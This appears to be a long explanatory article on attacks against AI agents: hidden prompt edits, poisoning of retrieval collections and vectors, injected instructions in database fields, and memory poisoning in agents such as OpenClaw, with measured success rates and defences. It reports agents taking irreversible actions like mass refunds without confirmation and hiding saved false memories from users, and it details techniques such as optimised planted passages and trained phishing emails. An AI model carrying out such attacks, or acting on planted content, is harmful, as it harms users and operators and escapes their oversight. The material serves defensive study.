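Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how hard it can be to find a less obvious effect of a prompt change. The company tested a line limiting the length of the model's messages for several weeks, found no problem, and added it to the system prompt. After complaints about quality, which also had two other causes, it ran more tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length limit included, so Anthropic withdrew it.

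A small drop takes many tests to detect. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks before an edit and 67% after it. If the operator tries each version on n separate tasks, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two scores by about

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 500 tasks for each version, the chance variation is 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the real drop. The operator would need nearly 1,900 tasks for each version for the drop to be twice the chance variation. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed. But an attacker could write an instruction that affected only one customer's claims, and a test of average performance would be unlikely to detect it.

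### Are these AI failures or ordinary software failures?

D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, regards the reported attack on Lilli as an ordinary software failure with wider effects. The attack relied on missing password checks and an unsafe database command, both of which programmers have known how to prevent for decades, and didn't involve tricking the model. In his words, "the model became the interface to a compromised application." Kiledjian agrees and calls the phrase "AI platform hack" effective marketing.

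Other accounts focus on the AI system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* lists the case alongside failures of AI models, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes it as a breach of "the prompt layer". CodeWall argues that companies have spent decades protecting code and servers while leaving prompts almost unguarded, though it offers no survey to support this.

D'Angelo is right about how the attackers got in or could have got in. A password check would have stopped CodeWall at that endpoint, a token with fewer permissions would have stopped the attack on Amazon, and a review that nobody could skip would have caught the edit to Grok. A company that responded to the Lilli case only by making its model more resistant to manipulation would leave the endpoint unprotected.

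The effects of editing an agent's instructions are harder to predict than the effects of editing ordinary code. A programmer who changes a refund limit in code can work out which refunds it will allow, but nobody can work out everything a model will do with a sentence in a prompt. Anthropic's limit on message length, for example, made its agent worse at programming. In July 2025 xAI had to experiment with individual lines of Grok's instructions to find out why the chatbot had begun praising Hitler, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, and the lines xAI blamed included one telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. An operator can use ordinary security measures to block unauthorised edits, but has to test the model's behaviour to learn what an edit did.

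### Does a rewritten prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* repeated a milder version, that such edits leave no traditional traces. The claim holds for security software that looks for altered program files or unfamiliar processes, because the edit changes only a row of data. Kiledjian considers CodeWall's wording too absolute, since a company may keep an audit log of its database, save old versions of its prompts or monitor for unusual activity.

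A database audit log can record each command, when it was sent and which account sent it. For the refund agent, it might show that the website's account changed the system prompt at 2:14 a.m. Operators often have to switch this logging on. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, does not log successful commands that change data by default. In a case like Lilli's, even a complete audit log would not identify the intruder, because the commands arrive through the website's own account. Investigators would have to match the time of the change against the web server's record of requests.

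Version history keeps the old text beside the new, so anyone who compared them would see a change from £100 to £1,000. But if the settings page saves the old version, an intruder who writes directly to the database can change the text without a copy being saved. The database can save the old version itself through a trigger, a rule that runs whenever a row changes. An intruder with full control of the database could still delete that copy, and the old text would be lost unless the operator also kept a copy elsewhere.

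The break-in can leave evidence even if the edit doesn't. CodeWall's agent caused a series of database errors before it got any data, and servers commonly log errors. McKinsey's investigators presumably relied on some records, and the strength of a "no evidence" finding depends on what those records covered. McKinsey has not said which records they had, how far back these went or whether they included changes to prompts.

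Amazon's case left a detailed record because software repositories store every change with its author and time. Zenity Labs used a public archive of the site's activity to recover items that had since disappeared from the repository's pages. Yet the malicious change stayed in the code for five days. Its description was identical to that of a genuine change, so someone skimming the history would have had little reason to open it.

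A history also doesn't help with text that was never added to it. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts as it had promised. But when it explained the antisemitic replies in July, it quoted a line that Willison could not find in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts there by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new version automatically.

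## What happens when the documents an agent searches are altered?

One false page in an agent's document collection can lead it to give a wrong answer or take a wrong action, even when its instructions are intact. For example, someone might add a page to the refund agent's policies saying that damaged goods no longer need a photograph. When the next customer reports a broken kettle, the agent may find that page and skip the check.

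More people can usually edit the documents an agent searches than can edit its system prompt. Staff write policies on a shared wiki, suppliers send manuals, and some agents search public websites. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

### Being found and being believed

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a planted document. The search must retrieve it for the question the attacker has in mind, and the model must then rely on it. The chance of success is therefore

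P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(relied on, given that it is retrieved)

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) added one plainly written false passage for each of 921 questions to a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered each question using the ten highest-ranked passages. The search retrieved the false passage for about 61.5% of the questions, and the model gave the false answer to 52.1% of those. Multiplying these rates gives 32%, close to the 32.8% of all questions to which the model gave the false answer. The difference probably comes from questions that the model got wrong in the same way without seeing the planted passage.

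An attacker can raise the first factor by making the planted page resemble the question. Suppose a customer's question has the embedding (1, 0), the genuine policy has (0.8, 0.6) and the planted page has (0.96, 0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity to the question is 1×0.8 + 0×0.6 = 0.8 for the genuine policy and 1×0.96 + 0×0.28 = 0.96 for the planted page.

If the agent retrieves one document, the model receives only the planted page, with no sign that another policy exists. If it retrieves two, the model receives both the planted page and the genuine policy, and its answer depends on which one it follows. If it retrieves five and four are genuine pages that state the real rule, the planted page is outnumbered. But an attacker who plants five pages with a similarity of 0.96 can fill all five places and again keep the genuine policy out of the context.

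A planted page can outrank a real one by repeating the user's question, because the search ranks pages by how closely they resemble it. Zou and colleagues put the question at the start of each false text, whereas a genuine policy rarely repeats a customer's words. When they planted the question without a false claim, the search always retrieved it, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. The false claim without the question filled about half the places in the search results and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts containing both succeeded 97% of the time.

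### The attacks of 2024

That 97% comes from a test with Google's PaLM 2 model and 100 questions. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a collection of 2.68 million. The attack succeeded 99% of the time in a collection of 5.2 million texts and 91% of the time in one of 8.8 million. The size of a collection gives little protection because the model receives only the few texts closest to the question. The planted texts appeared in the search results for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so an operator who tested the system with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

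These systems retrieved five texts, so the five planted ones often left no room for a correct one. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The 48% success rate with one planted text among five is a weaker counterexample than it appears. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that most questions in this collection bring up only one text with the correct answer, so the other three texts were often irrelevant.

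*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on agents that look up past cases or reference passages before acting. The search returns the planted entries when the user's request contains a particular trigger phrase, and otherwise the agent behaves almost normally. The researchers planted 20 entries among 23,000 driving experiences, 4 among 10,000 encyclopedia passages and 2 among 700 health-record tasks. On average, the search returned only planted entries for 81.2% of the requests with the trigger. The agent chose the attacker's action in 59.4% of those cases, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision in the driving task, in 62.6% of tests.

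The product of the first two rates is only 48%, probably because a mixture of planted and genuine entries sometimes sufficed. Lin and colleagues quote a success rate of at least 80% for AgentPoison, which matches the retrieval figure, not the final effect. In the health-record test, 2 of 700 records were poisoned, or nearly 0.3%, which exceeds the advertised limit of 0.1%.

The need for a trigger seriously hinders an attacker who wants to affect other people's requests. A dishonest customer of the refund agent could put the trigger in his own request, but he would still need a way to plant the entries.

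### Do the early success rates hold?

PoisonedRAG's high success rates hold for some systems and collections, but not for most. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on the same 2.68-million-text collection with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, its success rate fell from 97% to 62%. They then added more texts with correct answers, which displaced planted texts from the search results. The rate fell to 11% with a medium-sized addition and 3% with a large one. CorruptRAG-AK, an attack that makes each planted text more effective by presenting the correct answer as out of date, was less affected. Its success rate fell from 88% to 50% with the medium-sized addition and 20% with the large one.

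Korn tested the same kind of text on GPT-5-mini, with only one planted passage for each question. The table compares that text with the plain false passage in four kinds of system.

| How the system uses documents | Plain false passage | Optimised false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Searches once and answers | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Works as an agent that can search again | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Gives each document to a separate copy of the model, and the copies debate | 34.2% | 51.9% |
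| Writes small programs to sift through about 2,600 passages | 18.7% | 27.0% |

The search retrieved the optimised passage almost every time. In the simplest system, if the search had always retrieved the plain passage, its success rate would have risen from 32.8% to about 52%. The optimised passage reached 83%, and the rest of the increase came from its more persuasive wording. Improving the search would therefore solve less than half of the problem.

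An agent that could search again did much better than a system that searched once, perhaps because it found other sources that contradicted the planted one. The sifting system did best against the optimised passage, but it also processed far more genuine text, and Korn could not separate the effect of the extra text from that of the sifting.

These rates may not carry over to a company's own documents. Korn kept only questions for which the search normally finds a correct passage, and many of the answers are public facts that GPT-5-mini could have learned in training, unlike a shop's refund rules. The shop may also state each rule only once, which would make its documents more like the original test than the versions with extra correct texts. On the other hand, the attacker in these tests knows the exact question, while real customers use their own words. Zou and colleagues found, however,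 that rephrasing the questions reduced the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%.

Some newer tests use collections that are much easier to attack than they first appear. *ToxicRAG* (2026) draws on the collection of 2.68 million texts, but its main experiment indexes only 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, or little more than one per question. A separate experiment adds background documents. *Confundo* (2026) points out that tests also differ from real systems, which do not index documents verbatim. For example, if software cuts a planted page into chunks, the sentence meant to match the search may end up in a different chunk from the false claim.

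Vulnerability also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found Claude markedly more resistant than the others, though still vulnerable. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

### False facts and hidden instructions

A planted document can contain a false fact or an instruction. If a page falsely states that refunds need no photograph, a model that relies on the claim is doing its normal job with bad information. If a page instructs the model to ignore its task and send an email, the attack is called prompt injection, and it works only if the model treats data as a command.

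Planted instructions work better than false facts in some tests and worse in others. Zou and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded 62% of the time with PaLM 2, and false facts 97%. On the same collection, Zhang and colleagues found that instructions succeeded 94% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, and false facts 62%.

Defences also affect planted instructions and false facts differently. One method in Zhang and colleagues' tests, InstructRAG, has the model reason about which documents to trust. It reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 94% to 41%, but that of false facts only from 62% to 57%. Some developers also tell the model to accept no new instructions from retrieved text, but this gives it no reason to doubt a false fact. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) notes that such prompts reduce the risk from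 planted instructions but still depend on the model to tell data from instructions.

A hidden instruction can also do damage long after an attacker plants it. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park describes the security company Trend Micro's tests of Pandora, a test agent that answers questions from a database. In one scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in a part of a customer's order that customers fill in, such as the delivery notes. When a customer service employee later asks the agent to summarise that customer's purchases, the database returns the instruction along with the order, and the agent sends the employee's colleagues a phishing email that looks like a notice from the IT department.

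In another scenario, the attacker submits a post that contains an instruction and has a carefully chosen title. The system stores the post with an embedding of its title, so any user who later searches for something similar retrieves the instruction. Park reports no success rates, so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The phishing email also required a service that could send email without anyone approving it.

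### Altered vectors and labels

Someone who can write to the vector database can interfere with retrieval without changing the documents' text. In the earlier example, the genuine policy has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). If an attacker replaces that embedding with (0, 1), the policy's similarity to the question falls from 0.8 to 0, and the search will almost never return the policy for that question. An employee who opens the policy will find the correct text and may not understand why the agent doesn't use it.

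The same access lets the attacker make a false page easy for the agent to find. The attacker can give the page the embedding (1, 0), which has a similarity of 1 to the question regardless of what the page says. The text no longer needs to repeat the question, so the page can look like any other policy.

An attacker can also hide a document by changing its metadata, the labels stored with it. Many systems filter documents by date, language or status before they compare embeddings. If someone changes the refund policy's status from "current" to "withdrawn", the filter excludes the policy, however well it matches the question. A false date could also make an old policy look like the latest one.

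These examples follow from how the search works, but there is little evidence on how often such tampering succeeds. Mu and colleagues divide attacks on the construction of a vector database into planted false text and planted instructions, neither of which involves editing the vectors. An operator can check a suspicious vector by embedding the document again and comparing the two vectors. Labels are harder to check because the text may not show what they should be.

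An attacker without access to vectors or labels can still make good documents useless by planting text that leads the model to decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that one such attack worked on 85% of questions with the original collection, but on only 3% after they added the medium-sized set of correct texts.

### Defences when the agent searches

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against PoisonedRAG. The last column comes from a different attack, in which the search retrieved none of the planted texts, so it shows roughly how much each defence reduces performance when there is no attack.

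| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers with no planted text retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 99% |
| Reject embeddings of unusual length | 61% | 27% | 96% |
| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 60% | 27% | 96% |
| RobustRAG: answer from each document separately, then combine | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| TrustRAG: filter documents, then compare them with the model's own knowledge | 5% | 68% | 82% |

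**Agreement among documents.** RobustRAG halved the attack's success but lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points when there was no attack. It relies on how many documents agree, without checking which are genuine. If the refund agent retrieves one real policy and four planted ones, it will follow the planted ones. The majority can also be wrong without an attacker. If the shop shortened its return period from 60 days to 30 yesterday and four older pages still list 60, the agent will give the old answer.

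*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested an adapted version of the RobustRAG defence on Llama-3-8B, an older open model. With one planted text per question, the model endorsed the false answer to 20% of the questions in one collection, compared with 42% without the defence. With five planted texts, it endorsed 57% of the false answers that a second model could clearly judge. On questions with no planted texts, the defence kept 56 of 92 previously correct answers and lost 17, and the second model could not clearly judge the other 19.

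Having copies of the model debate each other worked no better in Korn's tests. Even with no planted text, the debating system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions. It also used 72% of the experiment's total computing time, partly because the copies ran one after another. Korn's version differs from the original design, so these results may understate how well debate can work.

TrustRAG did best under attack but had the lowest accuracy when the search retrieved no planted text. Dahal and Xiong also found that it greatly reduced endorsement of false answers. But they could not tell whether its answers stayed useful, because the judging model gave no clear verdict on 139 of 200 answers to clean questions. TrustRAG may also be a poor fit for the refund agent, since the model cannot use its own knowledge to determine what one shop's policy says.

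Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that refuses to answer when one search result scores suspiciously higher than the next, such as a planted page that scores 0.96 when the next page scores 0.8. With one planted text, it stopped 59 of 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in one collection, but only 32 of 64 in another. With five planted texts, it stopped none of 96 in the first collection and 1 of 92 in the second, because the planted texts all had high scores and none stood out. An attacker can therefore defeat this detector by planting more text, which also defeats a vote.

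The detector was set to reject about 1% of clean questions. At 1,000 conversations a week, the refund agent would turn away about ten honest customers. Filters that look for improbable wording can miss false text written smoothly by a language model, and can flag genuine manuals because they are full of part numbers and jargon. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that one such filter had limited effect on technical collections.

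Instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence is the easiest defence to add, but in Dahal and Xiong's tests it raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% in one collection and from 42% to 55% in the other. Newer models may respond differently, but an operator should test such an instruction before relying on it.

The way researchers count successful attacks can hide these effects. When Dahal and Xiong counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the false claim, TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 successes and cause 20 new ones. They read all 40 pairs of answers and found that 14 of the 20 apparent new successes mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

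The shop could let the agent search only policies that a named employee has approved. An outsider's page would then never enter the collection, so neither of the two conditions would come into play. This fails if an attacker takes over the employee's account or the employee approves a bad page. It also excludes customer messages and suppliers' manuals that the agent may need. None of these experiments measured how much protection the restriction gives or how many useful answers are lost. Permission filters limit what each user's search may return, but they don't check whether a permitted document is true.

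**Showing citations.** A citation lets a customer or employee open the page behind an answer, and an unfamiliar website may make them suspicious. A false page on the shop's own wiki probably won't, and citing it may even make the answer more convincing. A citation also doesn't help if the agent pays a refund before anyone reads it. Researchers haven't yet measured in these tests how often users would notice a planted source.

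Citations may be more useful to an investigator, who can remove a suspect document and ask the question again. When Dahal and Xiong removed the planted texts from one collection and repeated the questions, 87 of the 90 false answers that had appeared only after the attack disappeared.

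## What happens when false entries get into an agent's memory?

A false entry in an agent's memory can change what the agent does weeks after the agent saved it. The refund agent might read an email claiming that Maya's refunds no longer need a photograph, save the claim as a note, and skip the check the next time she asks for a refund. An attacker usually has to add or edit a page to poison a collection of documents. But an agent writes much of its own memory, so an attacker may only need to give it something to read.

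### Saving, recalling and acting

The attack has three stages. The agent saves the false claim, a later session recalls it into the context, and the model acts on it. The chance that it works in a given later session is

P(success) = P(saved) × P(recalled, given that it is saved) × P(acted on, given that it is recalled)

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measures separately how often false entries are saved, recalled and used. It calls the attack sleeper memory poisoning because a false entry does nothing until a later conversation brings it up. The researchers hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then gave the documents to six models that could save memories about their users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the false claims about a user's preferences or beliefs. When the user later asked about a related subject, the system recalled 91% of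 these entries, and the model's answers reflected 69% of those it recalled. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall rate of about 40%. When the user asked about something unrelated, the system recalled only 6% and the model used 2% of those, for an overall rate below 0.1%.

An attacker wants an entry that is relevant to many requests, or one that the agent loads every time. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md every time, so a false entry there skips the recall stage, while one in the daily notes reaches the agent only when a search retrieves it.

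An ordinary prompt injection affects the session in which the agent reads it, but a saved entry can affect any later session in which the agent recalls it. Deleting the original email doesn't help, because the saved entry remains. Saving can also remove the signs that something was wrong. The email about Maya's refunds may have come from an unfamiliar address, but the agent's note might say only "Maya: no photograph needed". In a later session, that note looks the same as one based on a real decision by the shop.

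### The OpenClaw study

Wang and colleagues tested how false memory entries affect a working OpenClaw agent. They installed it on a Mac Mini and connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. The accounts were live, but Stripe ran in test mode, so no real money moved. All emails went to addresses the researchers controlled.

The 12 scenarios were written by hand. In six, the agent leaked access keys, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, confidential work emails or psychiatric notes. In the other six, it did something hard to undo, such as refunding all recent charges, cancelling every subscription, ending a contract by email or deleting its own workspace.

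Most tests used two sessions. In the first session of the refund scenario, the agent was led to record in MEMORY.md that its owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. In the second, it received a request for "the usual refund pass" and issued the refunds. Without the false entry, the agent treated the refunds as a serious financial step and asked for confirmation.

The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action without asking first. Asking for confirmation counted as a successful defence, although a hurried owner might have approved the action. False facts were added to MEMORY.md or the current conversation, and false identity entries were added to the files that describe the agent and its owner.

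| Model | No poisoning | False facts | False identity entries | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but poisoning still raised the attack success rate against it from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%. Its result for skills combines malicious instructions written in a skill's text, of which it acted on only 3.3%, with malicious scripts, all of which it ran.

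The column for false facts also covers more than stored memory, since half of its tests planted the claim earlier in the same conversation. Based on the breakdown from Wang and colleagues, the rate for MEMORY.md alone is about 79% on average and 48% for Opus 4.6. Opus saved the false entry in 75% of the MEMORY.md tests. When the researchers put the entry in the file themselves, Opus acted on it in 80% of tests. Multiplying those two rates gives 60%, more than the 48% Opus reached, perhaps because its own notes were less persuasive than the researchers' wording.

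All these prompts reached the agent through Telegram, the messaging app its owner used to give it orders, which is a strong position for an attacker. The results are a reasonable guide to what could happen if someone took over the owner's messaging account or persuaded the owner to paste in a harmful request. They don't measure how often a stranger's email would get a false entry into MEMORY.md. The tests that started with the entry already in the file apply more widely, because their results don't depend on how it got there.

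### The cost of protecting the files

Wang and colleagues tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest rates under attack. The checklist in the last two rows is a security skill called GuardianClaw. It tells the agent to check, before an important action, whether the owner clearly requested the action, whether the action can be undone, and whether words such as "routine" make it sound safer than it is.

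| Defence | No poisoning | False facts | False identity entries | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Checklist installed | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Checklist installed and loaded at the start | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

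The checklist worked well against false entries, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they installed it without loading it, the agent didn't open it on its own, even before sensitive actions. The checklist was much weaker against malicious skills, because a script can do damage without the model evaluating the action.

These defences try to stop the agent from acting on a false entry. The researchers also tried to keep false entries out of the memory and identity files. Their "file protection" was an instruction in AGENTS.md, not a lock on the files. The agent was supposed to show its owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. Across the four models, this cut malicious writes from 87.0% to 5.0%. But legitimate writes, such as recording a real refund policy or a contact's details, fell from 100% to between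 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't tell malicious changes from legitimate ones, so protecting the files largely stopped the agents from learning. The conclusion about learning may be too pessimistic. The instruction required the agent to wait for the owner's answer, and the test seems to count an update as blocked if the agent had proposed it but not yet written it. If the owner had replied "yes", the agent would presumably have made most of the legitimate updates. The drawback would then be one more message for each saved preference, and some owners would soon approve everything without reading it.

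Approval also protects against some attackers better than others. If a stranger's email prompts the change, the owner sees a proposal he never asked for and may refuse it. But an attacker who controls the owner's Telegram account, as these tests in effect assumed, can approve the change himself.

### Planting a memory by email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a much weaker attacker, who could send only one email to an agent he had never used and would get no reply to learn from. The attack, MemGhost, succeeded only if the agent saved the false claim, showed the user no sign of having done so, and acted on it in a later session.

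The researchers trained a language model to write the emails by testing its attempts on a simulated personal agent and having a second model score them. An email scored highly if the agent saved its claim in a file that it always loads and didn't reveal this in its reply. The trained model then wrote one email for each of 56 new false claims, and the researchers sent these emails through a real mail server among harmless messages.

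MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. In these tests, the agent checked the mailbox on a schedule while its user was away. When the user asked for the check and read the answer, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Emails that simply told the agent to silently save the claim never worked on either model.

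These rates are higher than they would be for false claims in general because of how the cases were chosen. The researchers began with 200 claims and put each one directly into the memory of an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4. They kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended, and took the 56 test cases from those. If none of the 92 discarded claims could have worked, the 87.5% would correspond to about 47% of the original 200. An attacker could make the same selection, though, by first testing claims on his own copy of OpenClaw.

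The attack was much easier to notice when the user added "tell me what you checked and what actions you took" to the request. The attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% (one case in 56) on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But the added request mostly exposed the false entries rather than keeping them out of memory. OpenClaw still saved 67.9% of them, and 48.2% still affected later behaviour. The user would have had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. The added request also doesn't help with scheduled checks that nobody reads.

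Models that described their reasoning in their replies revealed the attack without being asked. MiniMax-M2.5 saved 98.2% of the false claims when the user requested the check, but the attack stayed hidden in only 21.4% of cases because the model's replies exposed it. Agents that explain less of what they are doing are more pleasant to use, but they make this kind of attack harder to notice.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests a similar attack, GhostWriter, which uses emails and calendar invitations. In one scenario, an email gives the attacker's address as a colleague's new one. The agent saves the address and later, when the user asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. The tests covered 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four small or older models, with simulated email and calendar tools.

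About 98% of the false claims entered memory, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time. The first figure is weak evidence of how persuasive the emails were, because these systems save nearly everything they process. The second rate varied with how the agent used its memories. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks as examples to learn from, acted on false entries less often than the other systems, in 28% to 63% of tests depending on the model. ExpeL may treat a memory as one way of doing a task, while the others treat it as a fact.

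When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to screen emails for prompt injections, it caught 85% of the injections that gave the agent orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A message announcing a new address, for example, contains no suspicious command. To catch a false one, the agent would need to know whether the address had really changed.

### Are memory files hard to overwrite?

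In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report that outside content rarely got two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to overwrite their own memory files. This seems to contradict the email studies, but the evidence is thin. The researchers tried such attacks only in an initial exploration, report no success rates for them, and say that the attacks "do not trivially succeed".

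MemGhost is compatible with that. Simple emails failed every time against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and the emails that worked had to be written by a specially trained model. Even a method that revised each email for up to 50 rounds failed every time against Sonnet 4.6. These models seem to resist careless attackers well, but they seem much more vulnerable to determined ones.

Gadgil and colleagues started their main experiments with the false entry already in a file, so they measured only what happened next. They ran each test ten times.

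| Model | Add code that reads a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never added the code that read the private key, but they usually installed the flawed package, which looked like a normal part of project setup. Newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5.5 recommended the planted credit card in every test, while GPT-5.2 did so in 40%. With only ten tests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The tests for the three goals also used different files, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest to achieve in general.

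An agent that refuses to follow a false entry may still leave it in place. When the researchers repeated the private-key test across several sessions, Opus 4.7 refused every time, but the entry was still in the file at the end of every run. In the credit-card test, it recognised the rule as an attack and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking before editing someone's files is reasonable, but a weaker model might load the same file later, since users often switch to a cheaper model in the middle of a project when they approach their usage limit.

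When an agent acts on a false entry, the result can also make the entry more convincing. Haiku 4.5 added the key-reading code in 60% of first sessions and in all second sessions. By the second session, the project already contained a file with the same code, which made the rule look like an established habit.

Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, found a much smaller effect. They wrote memory files that told coding agents to leave out security checks, presented either as a demand or as good engineering practice. On 36 programming tasks, the files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Eight points is about three tasks, which could easily be chance. Their agents included Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, a newer model than those in the other studies, but the attack's goal also differed.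 Installing a named package is one clear step, whereas writing insecure code is a general tendency that agents often show without any attacker. Some agents recognised the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | What the attacker could do | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Send one email | The agent saved the claim, kept quiet about it and acted on it later | 87.5% and 71.4% in scheduled checks |
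| Torres and colleagues | Send an email or calendar invitation | Saving and later action, separately | About 98% saved, about 60% acted on |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Put text in a document the user opens | All three stages, for related requests | 41% to 74% for preferences and beliefs, 3% to 66% for actions |
| Wang and colleagues | Write to the agent as its owner | A harmful action without confirmation | 64% to 74% on average |
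| Gadgil and colleagues | Edit a memory file | The agent followed the planted rule | 0% to 100% |
| Santos de Moura and Güler | Edit a memory file | Change in the share of secure code | −8 to +6 points |

Results can differ widely even for the same model. Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the false entries about actions in the sleeper study, but MemGhost succeeded against it 71.4% of the time. MemGhost wrote a new email for each claim, whereas the sleeper study used one reusable template. MemGhost's cases had also passed the selection described above, and many concerned facts or preferences, which Sonnet 4.6 saved far more often than entries about actions in the sleeper study too.

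The success of an attack also depends on the software around the model, so the same attack can have quite different success rates in two products that use the same model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false entry about preferences when Pulipaka and colleagues set it up like ChatGPT, but fewer when they presented documents and memory tools the way Claude or Gemini does.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack on the public websites of three assistants. It planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that the laboratory attacks carry over to real products, but they don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed, because the attempts were chosen from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

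### Five memory systems over many sessions

The most recent comparison, MemoryDojo from November 2026, follows one false entry through a long series of tasks. Yang and colleagues planted the attacker's text in the first session, then gave the agent ordinary office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. They tried a simple text first, then had a second model improve it using practice runs and a description of each memory system.

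The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna. In the last column, the agent's memory held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, simple text | Later tasks affected, improved text | Runs affected at least once, improved text | Later tasks affected, memory already full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 1.5% |
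| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 5.3% |

In Letta, the attack's effect depended heavily on where the false entry was stored. With the improved text, the attack affected about half of the runs and 46.3% of all later tasks, so it must have affected most of the tasks in the runs it affected. Letta always includes a small core memory in the context, so an entry stored there can influence everything that follows. When the memory was already full of harmless history, the false entry rarely reached the core, and the attack never affected a later task.

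The lower figures in the last column are probably closer to what an attacker would face with an agent that someone has used for months, because the false entry has to compete with many genuine ones when the agent searches its memory. But these runs also switched between four kinds of work, and the attack was less relevant to most of it, so the extra history doesn't account for the whole drop. Even a low rate per task can affect many runs. For Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of tasks, but 45% of runs were affected at least once.

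False entries also led to new ones, because an agent that acted on a false entry sometimes recorded the action as a new memory. With A-MEM and the improved text, 63% of the later sessions that recalled any of the attacker's content recalled at least one of these newer entries. Deleting only the original entry would leave the newer ones behind, which makes it harder to restore a clean memory.

### Companies that plant recommendations

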